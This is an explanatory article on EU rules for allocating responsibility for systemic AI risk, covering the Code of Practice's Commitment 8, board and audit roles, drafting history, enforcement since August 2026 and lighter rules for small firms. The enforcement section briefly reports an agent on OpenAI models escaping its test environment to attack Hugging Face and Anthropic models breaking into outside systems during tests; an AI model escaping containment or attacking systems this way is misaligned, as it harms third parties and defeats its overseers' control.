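# Executive and board responsibility for systemic AI risks, in large companies and in organisations without a board

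## Who answers for an AI model's risks inside an organisation

Corporate governance of systemic AI risk concerns who, inside an organisation that develops a very capable AI model, must manage the large-scale harm the model could do, who supervises those people, and who checks the work of both. Most companies settle such things privately, but the European Union has made them a regulatory matter for developers of the most capable models. Its AI Act, a 2024 law, requires these developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply, which includes writing down who holds which responsibility. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of this part of the Code, finds that providers most need clarification on the definition of responsibilities.

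The Code has a familiar kind of company in view, with a board, a team of executives and enough staff for some of them to check the others. A start-up, a university group or an open-source project may have none of this, and the AI Act can reach them too. The law firm UGGC Avocats, in *AI Act* (2025), paraphrases the definition of a provider: any natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other organisation that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, for money or for free. (A general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks and that others can build into their products.)

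### Systemic risk and the compute threshold

The heavier duties apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines, reproduced by PPC Land (2025), describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models and capable of significantly affecting the EU market. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that providers must always assess under the Code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over the model; offensive cyber operations; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for other systemic risks from their own models.

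Systemic risk can't be measured directly from a model, so the Act starts with the amount of computation used to train it. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. A chip that sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second would take almost 800 years to reach the threshold, while 3,000 such chips would take a little over three months. A small company with enough investors can rent that many chips, and the threshold applies regardless of how many employees it has.

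According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a provider must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it has, but it may challenge the presumption by arguing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it.

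The 10^25 threshold has become outdated. CSET's 2025 examples of models above it included GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer systems have since far surpassed. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security Chapter warned of this problem on the day the Code came out. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they said they had written for about 5 to 15 providers and cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 within a few years. The Act obliges the Commission to adjust the threshold as technology changes. In February 2026 LexisNexis, in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold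 a looming test for EU's AI Act*, expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the coming months and found that the Commission still had not committed to an update. The Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Act still gave 10^25 in early September 2026. If the threshold doesn't change, the providers newly above it will probably include organisations much smaller than those the drafters had in mind.

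The EU's amending law of July 2026 postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems but left the systemic-risk obligations on their original timetable, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The AI Office gained enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, some of them about safety and security, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). Signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice helps a provider with such a request, because the provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Signing does not give the provider a "presumption of conformity", which the Act reserves for harmonised standards, the technical standards that the EU has published in its Official Journal.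 *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) makes this distinction, correcting CSET's statement that signatories enjoy the presumption.

### Executives, boards and committees

Executives set a company's strategy and decide from day to day what it builds and sells. A board supervises them. The Code's term for the organ with both powers is the "management body". The Code's glossary separates this body's executive function (strategy and daily management) from its supervisory function (overseeing and monitoring the executives' decisions).

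National law determines how the management and supervisory functions are organised. In a one-tier company, the usual form in the United States and Britain, a single board includes executives, often the chief executive among them, and non-executive directors, who have no other job in the firm. The non-executives do most of the supervision. In a two-tier company, the standard example being the German stock corporation, a management board runs the business and a separate supervisory board appoints and monitors it. Nobody may sit on both. The phrase "the management body in its supervisory function" in a rule therefore refers to the supervisory board in Germany and, in practice, to a group of people within the single board in Delaware.

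Boards have substantial power over executives. An AI developer's board can, for example, replace a chief executive who keeps putting profit before safety, block a partnership with the military, or set up an ethics board (Schuett, 2022, *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*). But boards can struggle to know when to use that power, because non-executive directors work part-time and get most of their information about the company from the executives they supervise.

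Committees are a partial remedy. A few directors take one subject, such as the accounts or risk, study it in more depth than the full board has time for, and report back. If most of them are non-executives, they can also discuss the executives without them present. But a committee that hears only from management is no better informed than the full board. Schuett therefore argues that the board needs an ally inside the company who does not work for management.

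### The three lines model

That ally has a place in the three lines model, a scheme for dividing up risk work that the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, published in 2013 and revised in 2020. The people in the first line make the product and manage the risks it creates. The second line provides expertise they lack, and monitors and challenges how they handle risk. The third line is internal audit, a unit independent of management that examines the work of the first two lines and reports to the board. Because the first two lines are part of management, only the third can tell the board things that management would prefer it not to know.

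Schuett could not determine where the model came from. A similar model appears in a 1999 paper by the Basel Committee, the international body of banking supervisors, and the model spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it. By 2015, 75% of the internal auditors who answered a survey across 166 countries said their organisation followed it (the survey left out those who had never heard of it). In a 2021 survey of audit heads in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the figure was 88%.

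His article applies the model to AI developers. In the first line, responsibility starts with the leaders of individual research projects or products and rises to an executive such as the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer. He advises against splitting this final responsibility between several executives. The second line consists mainly of the risk management and legal teams, and a chief risk officer is solely accountable for the risk process. The third line tests whether the process works. It might check whether researchers can get round a policy that requires them to assess the social effects of their work. It might also hire outsiders to attack a model before release to see whether the first two lines missed anything.

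According to Schuett, the big technology companies already had risk and audit teams in 2022, but these focused mostly on lawsuits and reputation and needed to be directed towards AI. Medium-sized research laboratories, among which he counted DeepMind and OpenAI, usually had neither team and would have to create one or give the task to at least one person. Expectations have since become stricter. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses the documents in which developers explain how they limit severe risks, includes among its criteria an executive risk officer with sufficient resources, an internal audit function and a board committee that oversees risk decisions.

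Nobody really knows whether the three lines model reduces risk. Schuett found no high-quality study of the question. The closest evidence concerns only internal audit and comes from a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany. Managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of units without an audit, but the sample was small and perceived risk may differ from actual risk. Scandals at companies with three lines are weak evidence against the model, though these companies may have implemented it badly. Its popularity is weak evidence in its favour, but companies may simply have copied each other.

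In a 2015 critique summarised by Schuett, Arndorfer and Minto argue that companies reward the first line for profit rather than caution, that the second line is too close to the first and often lacks the skill to challenge it, and that the quality of the third depends on the individual auditors. Zhivitskaya adds that the second line may see only what the first chooses to show it. This problem is probably worse at an AI developer than at a bank, because the few people who understand a new model well are usually the ones who trained it.

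### The four responsibilities

The Code divides the work along the same lines and adds the board, giving four responsibilities. Risk ownership means managing the risks, including responding to serious incidents, and it belongs with the people whose work creates those risks. Support and monitoring means helping the risk owners and checking how they manage the risks. Assurance means independently checking whether the risk management is adequate and reporting the result to the supervisory body. Risk oversight means that this body uses the result to supervise the whole process. Each signatory may distribute the four responsibilities as its structure allows, subject to more specific terms on who should hold each one.

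Suppose a developer's new model is better than expected at planning biology experiments. The head of research, who owns the risk, has to find out how dangerous this is and add safeguards. The chief risk officer checks whether the tests were hard enough and whether the safeguards hold. Internal audit examines why the company didn't predict the result and whether its testing procedure would catch the next case. The board committee reads the accounts from the chief risk officer and internal audit, and asks the chief executive why the release date has not moved. If the head of research did all four jobs, they would be checking their own work, and the board would hear about the problem only if they chose to mention it.

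### Why rules ask for names, and what can go wrong

Schuett describes several ways an organisation can fail to manage a risk. Nobody may have the job, two teams may each assume that the other has it, or the person who has it may lack the expertise, information or time to do it. Naming one person to manage the risk deals with the first two problems. Schuett also quotes an old objection to the three lines model from Davies and Zhivitskaya, that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Extra layers of checking can make everyone feel that somebody else will catch the mistake, and naming a responsible person at each layer is meant to prevent that.

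The main worry is that the person named as responsible may lack the means to do the job. A company can appoint a head of safety, print the title in its public documents, and leave that person without staff or any say over the release date. When something goes wrong, the company can blame the head of safety, and the executives who made the decision keep their jobs. This is worse than naming no one, because regulators and the board will have believed that somebody was in charge.

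The Code addresses this through a separate commitment that requires management bodies to oversee the allocation of people, money, access to information and computing power to everyone who holds one of the responsibilities. Including computing power is sensible because a safety team needs to run the model at scale to test it properly. But this minimum list does not include authority to delay or stop a release, and a well-funded officer may still become the scapegoat if the chief executive can overrule them.

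In a very small organisation, the person formally responsible for the model's risks is often a founder who holds all the power, so the worry is instead that nobody is in a position to object.

### Three organisations

Three invented organisations show how responsibility for a model's risks depends on size and legal form. Organisation A is a company of 2,000 people with a chief risk officer and an internal audit team. Its board consists mostly of outside directors and has a risk committee. Organisation B is a start-up of 40 people whose board consists of one outside director and the two founders, one of whom leads research while the other runs the business. Organisation C is a research project of volunteers who train models on university computers and give the models away. C has no legal personality, so it cannot sign a contract or employ anyone in its own name. It is unlikely to reach the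 threshold of 10^25 operations on borrowed machines, but the Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

| Responsibility | A: company of 2,000 | B: start-up of 40 | C: volunteer project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Yes: heads of research and product | Yes: the founder who leads research | In part: whoever leads the training run, as long as the others agree |
| Oversight | Yes: the board's risk committee | In part: one outside director, whom the founders can outvote | No |
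| Support and monitoring | Yes: the chief risk officer | In part: the other founder, on top of running the business | In part: volunteers who offer to test the model |
| Assurance | Yes, once internal audit has learned to examine AI work | No, unless B pays an outside auditor | No |

Every post exists at A, so its weak spots are skill and willingness. B can fill most of the roles imperfectly, but only by giving several to the same two people. The business founder monitors the research founder, but also owns a large share of the company and wants the same launch. An outside auditor would help, though Schuett points out that outsiders lack context, companies hesitate to show them sensitive work, and an audit covers only one point in time. He recommends external audit as a complement to internal audit, which B does not have.

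C's problem is different, since the university has never agreed to supervise the model's risks. It can cut off access to the computers, but that would have little effect once the volunteers have published the model. Outside researchers might well examine the model for free, but the Code defines assurance as something that a supervisory body or another suitable independent body receives, and C has no such body to read their report.

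## The four responsibilities in the EU Code of Practice and who must hold them

Organisation A has somebody in every post, but under the Code it also matters what else those people do. Commitment 8 of the Safety and Security Chapter in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules in three measures. Measure 8.1 covers who holds the responsibilities, Measure 8.2 covers the resources those people need, and Measure 8.3 covers the company's attitude to risk.

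### Two layers in Measure 8.1

Measure 8.1 requires a signatory to define at least the four responsibilities (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, assurance) and distribute them across the levels of its organisation. The Code lists five levels: the management body in its supervisory function or another suitable independent body, the management body in its executive function, the operational teams, internal assurance providers such as an audit department, and external ones such as a hired auditor. The assurance providers are included only if available. The distribution must be "suitable" for the signatory's governance structure and complexity, which gives signatories a lot of discretion.

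The Code supplements this general duty with a detailed arrangement that sets conditions for each responsibility. If a signatory follows all of it, as appropriate for the risks of its models, the AI Office presumes that the signatory has fulfilled Measure 8.1. A signatory may choose another structure but must then be ready to explain why that structure is suitable. Most large companies will probably adopt the detailed arrangement, because it mainly describes posts they already have.

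The presumption covers only Measure 8.1, so a company that assigns every responsibility correctly can still fall short on resources or risk culture. It is also separate from the AI Act's "presumption of conformity".

### The detailed arrangement for a large company

Ownership goes to the executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or product. They delegate parts of it to the managers of particular research areas or products. At A, the head of research might own the overall risks of a new model, while the manager of the biology team owns the risk that it helps people make pathogens.

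Ownership includes responding to serious incidents, for which the Code sets short deadlines. If one of A's models contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach, A must send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning of the model's involvement. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten days for a death. A final report with a root cause analysis is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. The head of research therefore needs a deputy and an on-call procedure as well as a title.

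At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer or a vice president in charge of the safety framework, is responsible for support and monitoring, which includes carrying out risk assessments. Whoever holds this responsibility must not also be responsible for research, product development or any other core business that may produce systemic risk. This is the only outright prohibition in Measure 8.1, and the easiest condition for outsiders to check. Suppose A's head of product resigns and the chief executive asks the chief risk officer to run the department for six months. Once the officer takes over, A no longer meets the conditions of the detailed arrangement, however scrupulous the officer is, and has to defend its structure under the general duty.

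Measure 8.1 assigns oversight to a specific committee of the management body in its supervisory function, such as a risk or audit committee, or to one or more suitable independent bodies. A's risk committee meets this condition. It would still do so if it met twice a year and none of its members understood how the company tests its models, because the measure sets no minimum for how often the committee meets or what its members know.

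Assurance goes to somebody like a head of internal audit, who tells the supervisory body whether the risk management is adequate. An internal audit department "or equivalent" supports this person, along with external assurance as appropriate. A's auditors know accounts and contracts better than they know AI models, so its head of audit would probably have to hire engineers or pay an outside testing firm. (Small and mid-sized signatories get lighter versions of every condition except ownership.)

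Measure 8.1 describes both the risk owner and the monitoring officer as members of "the management body in its executive function", which fits American companies badly. In a German stock corporation, the phrase means members of the management board. In a Delaware company, the legally appointed body is a single board, on which a head of research or a vice president rarely sits. The Code gives these titles as examples, so the drafters presumably meant the senior executive team. Read literally, the text would require most American developers to put their chief risk officers on the board. If the AI Office issues guidance on Measure 8.1, it could usefully start by clarifying this phrase.

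### Resources and risk culture

Measure 8.2 covers people, money, information and computing power. These resources must be appropriate for the systemic risks of the signatory's models, and the management body must oversee how the company allocates them. Suppose company A plans to release a model in six weeks, and the product team and the safety team both want the same 2,000 chips. Under Measure 8.2, the board can't just leave this to the two team leaders. It has to know how the company settles such conflicts and ask whether the safety team got enough chips to run its tests. But the Code sets no amount or benchmark, such as a share of the training budget, and most non-executive directors would struggle to say how much is enough.

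Measure 8.3 requires a "healthy risk culture", which sounds vague, and the Code gives seven examples of what would indicate one:

- Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the safety framework clearly to staff.
- People can challenge decisions about systemic risk.
- Staff who assess risks have incentives and enough independence to do so without bias.
- In anonymous surveys, staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework.
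- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports.
- The company reminds workers every year of its policy on protecting whistleblowers.
- The company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they have good reason to believe.

Some of these are easier to fake than others. A's chief executive can send round an email about the framework in an afternoon. A record of reports that led to changes is harder to fake, because an auditor could ask A for the last ten reports and what happened after each. Survey results fall in between, because A writes the questions.

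### From two sentences to a page

The first draft, of November 2024, covered the subject in two short provisions. Signatories would allocate responsibility and resources for systemic risk at the executive level and for its oversight at the board level, "such as by establishing a risk committee". Under a neighbouring measure, they would assess their safety framework every year and present the result to the board. The drafters asked whether the provisions should vary with the size of the provider and whether to add other examples.

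In the AI Office's long survey, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), participants gave each measure one of four ratings, from removing it entirely to leaving it nearly as it stood. They could also propose a KPI (key performance indicator), a concrete sign that a signatory is keeping its commitment. The AI Office promised to keep responses confidential, so the public record of what people asked for consists mainly of the drafters' summaries, which usually attribute a request to "stakeholders" without saying which ones.

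The second draft, of December 2024, was more concrete. Its Commitment 14 included potential indicators based on the three lines model. A large signatory would have a chief risk officer with a well-staffed risk department, and a board committee with an internal audit team reporting directly to it. The supervisory body would also receive at least all the information that the company documents for the authorities. According to the drafters, stakeholders had suggested stronger oversight, for example through internal audit and a healthy risk culture, and wanted language that suited different organisational structures, including those without a distinct board.

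In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025), Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues reported that some stakeholders found the commitment too prescriptive. They attributed this partly to some readers mistaking the indicators for requirements. Stakeholders also often asked which existing standards would count as compliance. The drafters responded by stating the general goal first and then describing ways to meet it, which is why Measure 8.1 has two layers. They dropped indicators from the whole Code but kept most of those on responsibility as conditions in the detailed arrangement.

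In the third draft, a company could also qualify for the presumption by following one of four general schemes: two risk management standards from the International Organization for Standardization, the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST, or the three lines model. The final text of July 2025 omits this option.

| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
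| Ownership | Executive level | Appropriate levels across the organisation | Heads of research or product | The same, plus the response to serious incidents |
| Support and monitoring | Not mentioned separately | Chief risk officer with a well-staffed department | Chief risk officer without product duties, supported by a central risk function | At least one executive without product duties |
| Oversight | Board level, for example a risk committee | Committee with all the information documented for the authorities | A specific committee | A specific committee or another suitable independent body |
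| Assurance | Yearly assessment presented to the board | Internal audit reporting directly to the committee | Internal audit, independent of the executives | Internal audit "or equivalent" |
| General standards accepted instead | No | No | Yes | No |

The final version is stricter than the third draft in one respect. A developer can no longer rely for the presumption only on a general standard such as ISO 31000, which applies to any organisation. In most other respects the final version is looser. It no longer requires a department to support the risk officer. It also no longer requires internal audit to be organisationally independent from the executives or refers to professional audit standards, and the audit work now only has to be "appropriate". The third draft had already removed the explicit minimum of information for the board, though the general promise of "access to information and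 knowledge" in Measure 8.2 may partly replace it. The final text does not explain these changes. The wider choice of oversight bodies probably responds to comments from providers with unusual structures, because the third draft invited comments on where it still failed to fit different organisational forms.

Stakeholders' positions are clearer on two related subjects, self-assessment and external testing. Providers in particular complained that the regular self-assessments in the second draft would create a lot of paperwork without a matching gain in safety. Oliver and colleagues then removed one of the two assessments and made the other less frequent. Providers also objected to strict rules on external testing, because they feared the rules would become a system of prior approval, and pointed out that few outside assessors existed. Other stakeholders insisted on mandatory external testing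 before release. The argument about responsibilities probably had the same two sides, though the drafters don't say so.

The final Code also weakened protection for whistleblowers. The first draft included a measure on it, and in the third draft Oliver and colleagues made non-retaliation a separate commitment. Soder and Prović (2025) wrote in *From Code to Compliance* that the final text only refers to the existing EU directive on whistleblowers, which probably does not protect employees in the United States. This is slightly too harsh, because non-retaliation is still the last of the seven examples under Measure 8.3, without a geographical limit. But a commitment that would have bound every signatory is now one possible indicator of a healthy culture, and a company can argue that it shows such a culture in other ways.

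### What a signature commits a company to

Signing the Code creates no new legal obligations. The European Commission describes it as guidance on meeting existing duties under the AI Act. Article 55, the relevant provision, requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. It does not mention board committees or chief risk officers, so if A abolished its risk committee, the Commission could not fine it for that alone. The Commission would have to argue that A, without a committee or anything equivalent, was failing to mitigate the risks of its models.

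When a provider signs the Code, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether the provider keeps to it, and promises more predictability and less paperwork. Oliver and colleagues noted in the preamble to the third draft that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) points out that a provider that doesn't sign may demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods. Soder and Prović expect such providers to face closer scrutiny, however, which would make the Code the practical route for most. They also observe that the Code shows how the Commission is likely to interpret the Act. A provider that rejects the Code may therefore still have to answer questions based on it.

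The European Commission promised that, until 2 August 2026, it would treat a signatory that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. A company that signed in the summer of 2025 therefore had about a year to make changes such as appointing a risk officer or setting up a committee.

The published list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Companies can also sign single chapters. xAI signed the Safety and Security Chapter, so Commitment 8 applies to it, but rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Commitment 8 applies to fewer companies than signed the Code, because the Safety and Security Chapter concerns only providers of models with systemic risk, and several smaller signatories have no such model.

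### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts, so the €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

Its first step was to send information requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq dates them to 29 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the AI Office, so he may well have seen the requests arrive. Mondaq may have taken its date from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, who announced the requests on LinkedIn that weekend.

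One of the two sets of requests covered how providers protect their models from physical, human and AI-related threats, use independent external evaluations, and monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq distinguishes the two sets, but some press reports describe 30 companies answering questions about safety, which probably overstates the number. A request is not an accusation, but it must state that the provider can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

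The requests followed incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. In mid-July an agent running on OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the Commission was in close contact with both companies. On 11 September Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

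By October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, and Virkkunen said that its tools were sufficient, according to Arab 48. The AI Office is building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to Mätzler. An employee at A who thinks the risk committee is a sham can now report it through these channels.

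Staffing constrains enforcement. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people shortly before the powers began. A year earlier, Soder and Prović had counted about 33 models above the compute threshold and warned that the Code's success would depend on whether the AI Office could build enough expertise. A unit of this size will probably examine dangerous capabilities and security before it examines how companies allocate responsibilities. Mondaq's list of subjects for the safety requests omits that allocation, and Commitment 8 has not yet had a public test.

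### Is this form without substance?

A sceptic could say that Commitment 8 regulates job titles, because a company earns the presumption by assigning responsibilities to the right people, whether or not any of them ever changes a decision. The paperwork is also easy to produce. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a complete example of a safety framework for a hypothetical developer, including a part on risk responsibility based on the Code, and has released it into the public domain. METR meant the example to help developers, and it is useful, but a careless company could copy the text and change only the name.

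The drafters were aware of the danger. Among the principles in the third draft, Oliver and colleagues list that measures should be robust against circumvention and should avoid unnecessary proxies. An organisation chart is a proxy because it can't show whether somebody would delay a dangerous model, which is what matters. We have to piece together their reasons for accepting it anyway from the notes on the drafts. Providers differ in size and legal form, and a single compulsory structure would suit some of them badly. The drafters also wanted to let companies use less burdensome methods that achieve equal or better safety. These are fair reasons for the flexible first layer of Measure 8.1, but they don't explain why the drafters removed the independence of internal audit from the detailed arrangement, which is optional anyway.

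Some of the commitment has substance. The ban on combining risk monitoring with product work removes a real conflict of interest. Resources and the handling of internal reports leave evidence that an auditor can check. The Code also requires signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk management and to show them to the AI Office on request. If A's records contain four objections from the chief risk officer and no delayed launch, the AI Office can ask why. However, a signatory may wait for the request before compiling this record, and an account written afterwards is likely to be tidier than what happened.

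Commitment 8 also has to be read with the chapter's other commitments, under which a signatory defines in advance which risks it will accept, compares its test results with those limits, and decides on that basis whether to go ahead. The people named as responsible have more influence when they can point to a written limit. A risk officer can then tell the chief executive that the model has exceeded the company's own limit, rather than reporting only a bad feeling about it.

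The word "appropriate" is a bigger weakness, in my view of the text's own logic, than the job titles are.

The glossary defines "appropriate" partly by reference to best practice, and defines best practice as what providers of models with systemic risk accept among themselves. If every large developer gives its risk department few resources, that starts to look appropriate. The AI Office could ask for what the risk requires instead of what competitors do, but it would need the staff and the confidence to argue the point.

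The incidents of summer 2026 provide little evidence for or against the Code's division of responsibilities. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Code, and this did not prevent the break-ins. But both were still in their year of leniency, and nobody outside the companies knows how far they had carried out Commitment 8 or whether a different division of responsibilities would have helped.

### The compliance officer under the Digital Services Act

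The EU already had a stricter model in Article 41 of the Digital Services Act, its 2022 law on online services. The article applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must set up a compliance function that is independent of its operational work and has enough authority, standing and resources. The head of this function is a senior manager who reports directly to the management body and can warn it about risks. The company must give the Commission the head's name and contact details, and may not remove the head without the management body's prior approval.

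The second draft of the Code cited Article 41 when it adopted the term "management body", but the Code did not adopt the article's protections. Suppose A's chief risk officer delays a launch by a month and the chief executive replaces them the next morning. Measure 8.1 does not prevent this, and the example of non-retaliation in Measure 8.3 would help only if the officer had taken the matter to the authorities. Under a rule like Article 41, the chief executive would have to explain the dismissal to the board first.

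Article 41 is narrower in other ways. It does not make the heads of product responsible for the risks they create, and it gives the compliance officer no power to stop a product. Its protection against dismissal also depends on the board's independence, because a board that the chief executive dominates will approve the dismissal. Still, A could adopt the same protection with a single board resolution, at almost no cost, and the Code allows this.

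## The EU Code's lighter rules for small and mid-sized firms

Organisation B, the start-up of 40 people, can't copy A's arrangement because it has only one outside director, who can't form a committee alone, and both of its executives work on getting the product out. To allow for such limits, the Code relaxes some conditions for SMEs (small and medium-sized enterprises) and SMCs (small mid-caps, the next size up). Together the two classes cover firms with up to 749 employees, which is large for an AI laboratory.

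### What the Code relaxes

Three of the four conditions in Measure 8.1 are lighter for small and mid-sized firms. For oversight, one member of the supervisory body may take primary responsibility in place of a committee. For support and monitoring, at least one person in the executive part of the management body must have the task. For assurance, the firm needs no audit department, because the supervisory body may itself assess risk management periodically, for example by approving the firm's yearly review of its safety framework.

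Under the monitoring condition, a founder who runs research at a small firm may probably also monitor the risks of that research, though the text doesn't settle this. The sentence on small firms comes right after the ban on combining monitoring with research or product work, and neither repeats the ban nor lifts it. If the ban still applied, the sentence would add nothing, because the general condition already requires at least one executive to monitor risks.

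The Code has no lighter rule on risk ownership for smaller firms, probably because every developer has somebody who runs research and can own the risks. B's research founder owns them on the same terms as A's head of research.

Outside Measure 8.1, the relief is modest. Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. A small signatory may give less detail, but only "to the extent necessary to reflect size and capacity constraints". Signatories should also have outside evaluators test most new models before release and give outside evaluators free access to them afterwards. A small signatory may contact the AI Office about these two duties, and the Office may offer support or resources but doesn't have to. Its evaluation unit had 36 people this summer, so its ability to help may be limited.

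The rest of the chapter applies to B in full. The Code suggests that testers hold a doctorate, have developed a well-regarded evaluation method or have about three years of relevant experience, and it considers 20 business days appropriate for most tests. The few people at B who understand the model could therefore be busy with testing for a month.

### The legal basis, and the second draft

The basis for the relief is Recital 8 of the Code, under which simplified ways of complying should be possible for SMEs and SMCs "as proportionate". Its example is that they may be exempt from some reporting commitments under Article 56(5) of the AI Act, which provides that performance indicators and reporting commitments should reflect differences in size and capacity. That supports shorter Model Reports well enough, but it is weaker support for Measure 8.1, because who monitors the research founder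 has little to do with reporting.

Recital 3 cites a different part of the same article, Article 56(2)(d), for the principle that risk assessment and mitigation should be proportionate to the risks. The Code's glossary counts the allocation of responsibilities as a form of mitigation. On that logic, the number of checks on B's research founder should depend mainly on what B's model can do.

The mismatch probably comes from the drafting history. In Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024), the small-firm terms were performance indicators, which Article 56(5) does cover. The drafters later dropped indicators and turned these into conditions, but kept the distinction by size.

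Under the second draft's indicators, an SME would make one named member of the executive team responsible for risk management, with "sufficient staffing, time, and support". Part of the supervisory body would oversee this work, with the resources to do so. The final condition for the executive no longer mentions staffing, time or support, although Measure 8.2 still requires appropriate resources in general. The final text also extends the relief to SMCs, which the second draft's indicators did not mention, and so roughly triples the maximum headcount at which a developer can do without a risk committee.

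### The four responsibilities at organisation B

Under the lighter conditions, B's two founders and its outside director could divide the responsibilities like this:

| Responsibility | Who may hold it at B | Whose work this person checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The research founder | Nobody's, apart from the staff's |
| Support and monitoring | The business founder, or the research founder again | The research founder's |
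| Oversight | The outside director | Both founders' |
| Assurance | The board in its supervisory function, in practice the outside director again | Both founders', and the director's own oversight |

Suppose the research founder takes on the monitoring too, because the business founder can't interpret the test results. A new model then scores just below the firm's limit for help with biological weapons. The research founder proposed that limit, designed and ran the test, and will write the yearly review of whether the framework works. If the test was too easy, only the research founder is in a position to notice. The outside director approves the review without any other source of information. Two people now cover all four responsibilities, but B could still claim the presumption that it has fulfilled Measure 8.1.

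Assurance provides little independent check at B. At A, the head of audit examines the work and reports the result to the risk committee, whereas B's outside director both examines the work and receives the result. If the whole board votes on the review instead, the founders hold two of the three votes on whether their own work is adequate.

B can improve on this at no cost by giving the monitoring to the business founder and leaving the approval of the review to the director alone. The business founder wants the launch as much as anyone, but would at least have to sign a risk assessment that someone else's work depends on.

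The AI Office could also object to B's structure, because the presumption holds only if a signatory follows the conditions "as appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models", and this wording also covers the small-firm versions. The Office could tell B that a single founder is enough for a mediocre model but not for one of the most capable in the world. B would then have to defend its structure under the general duty in Measure 8.1.

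The lighter rules are the worst fit for firms without a supervisory body. A GmbH, the usual German private company, has managing directors and shareholders but, at B's size, normally no supervisory board. The small-firm version of assurance mentions only "the management body in its supervisory function", whereas the general version also accepts another suitable independent body. The condition written for large companies may therefore suit a 40-person GmbH better, if the firm can find people to sit on such a body.

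### Who counts as small

The Code's glossary doesn't define SME or SMC, but it adopts any definition in Article 3 of the AI Act. The legal alert *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the amending law of July 2026 added definitions of both to that article, which previously had neither. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an SMC is a firm that is too big to be an SME, has fewer than 750 employees, and has either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet total of at most €129 million.

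The standard EU definition of an SME comes from the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 6 May 2003* (2003). An SME has fewer than 250 staff and an annual turnover of at most €50 million "and/or" a balance sheet total of at most €43 million. The "and/or" matters a great deal for AI developers, because a firm that meets the headcount limit needs to meet only one of the two financial limits. According to the recitals, the definition allows this because traders naturally have higher turnover than manufacturers.

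A laboratory with 50 staff, no sales and a billion euros in the bank would count as an SME. It has fewer than 250 staff, and its turnover is below the ceiling. Because it passes the turnover test, it doesn't matter that its balance sheet is more than 20 times the limit. With 49 staff, it would also qualify as a "small enterprise".

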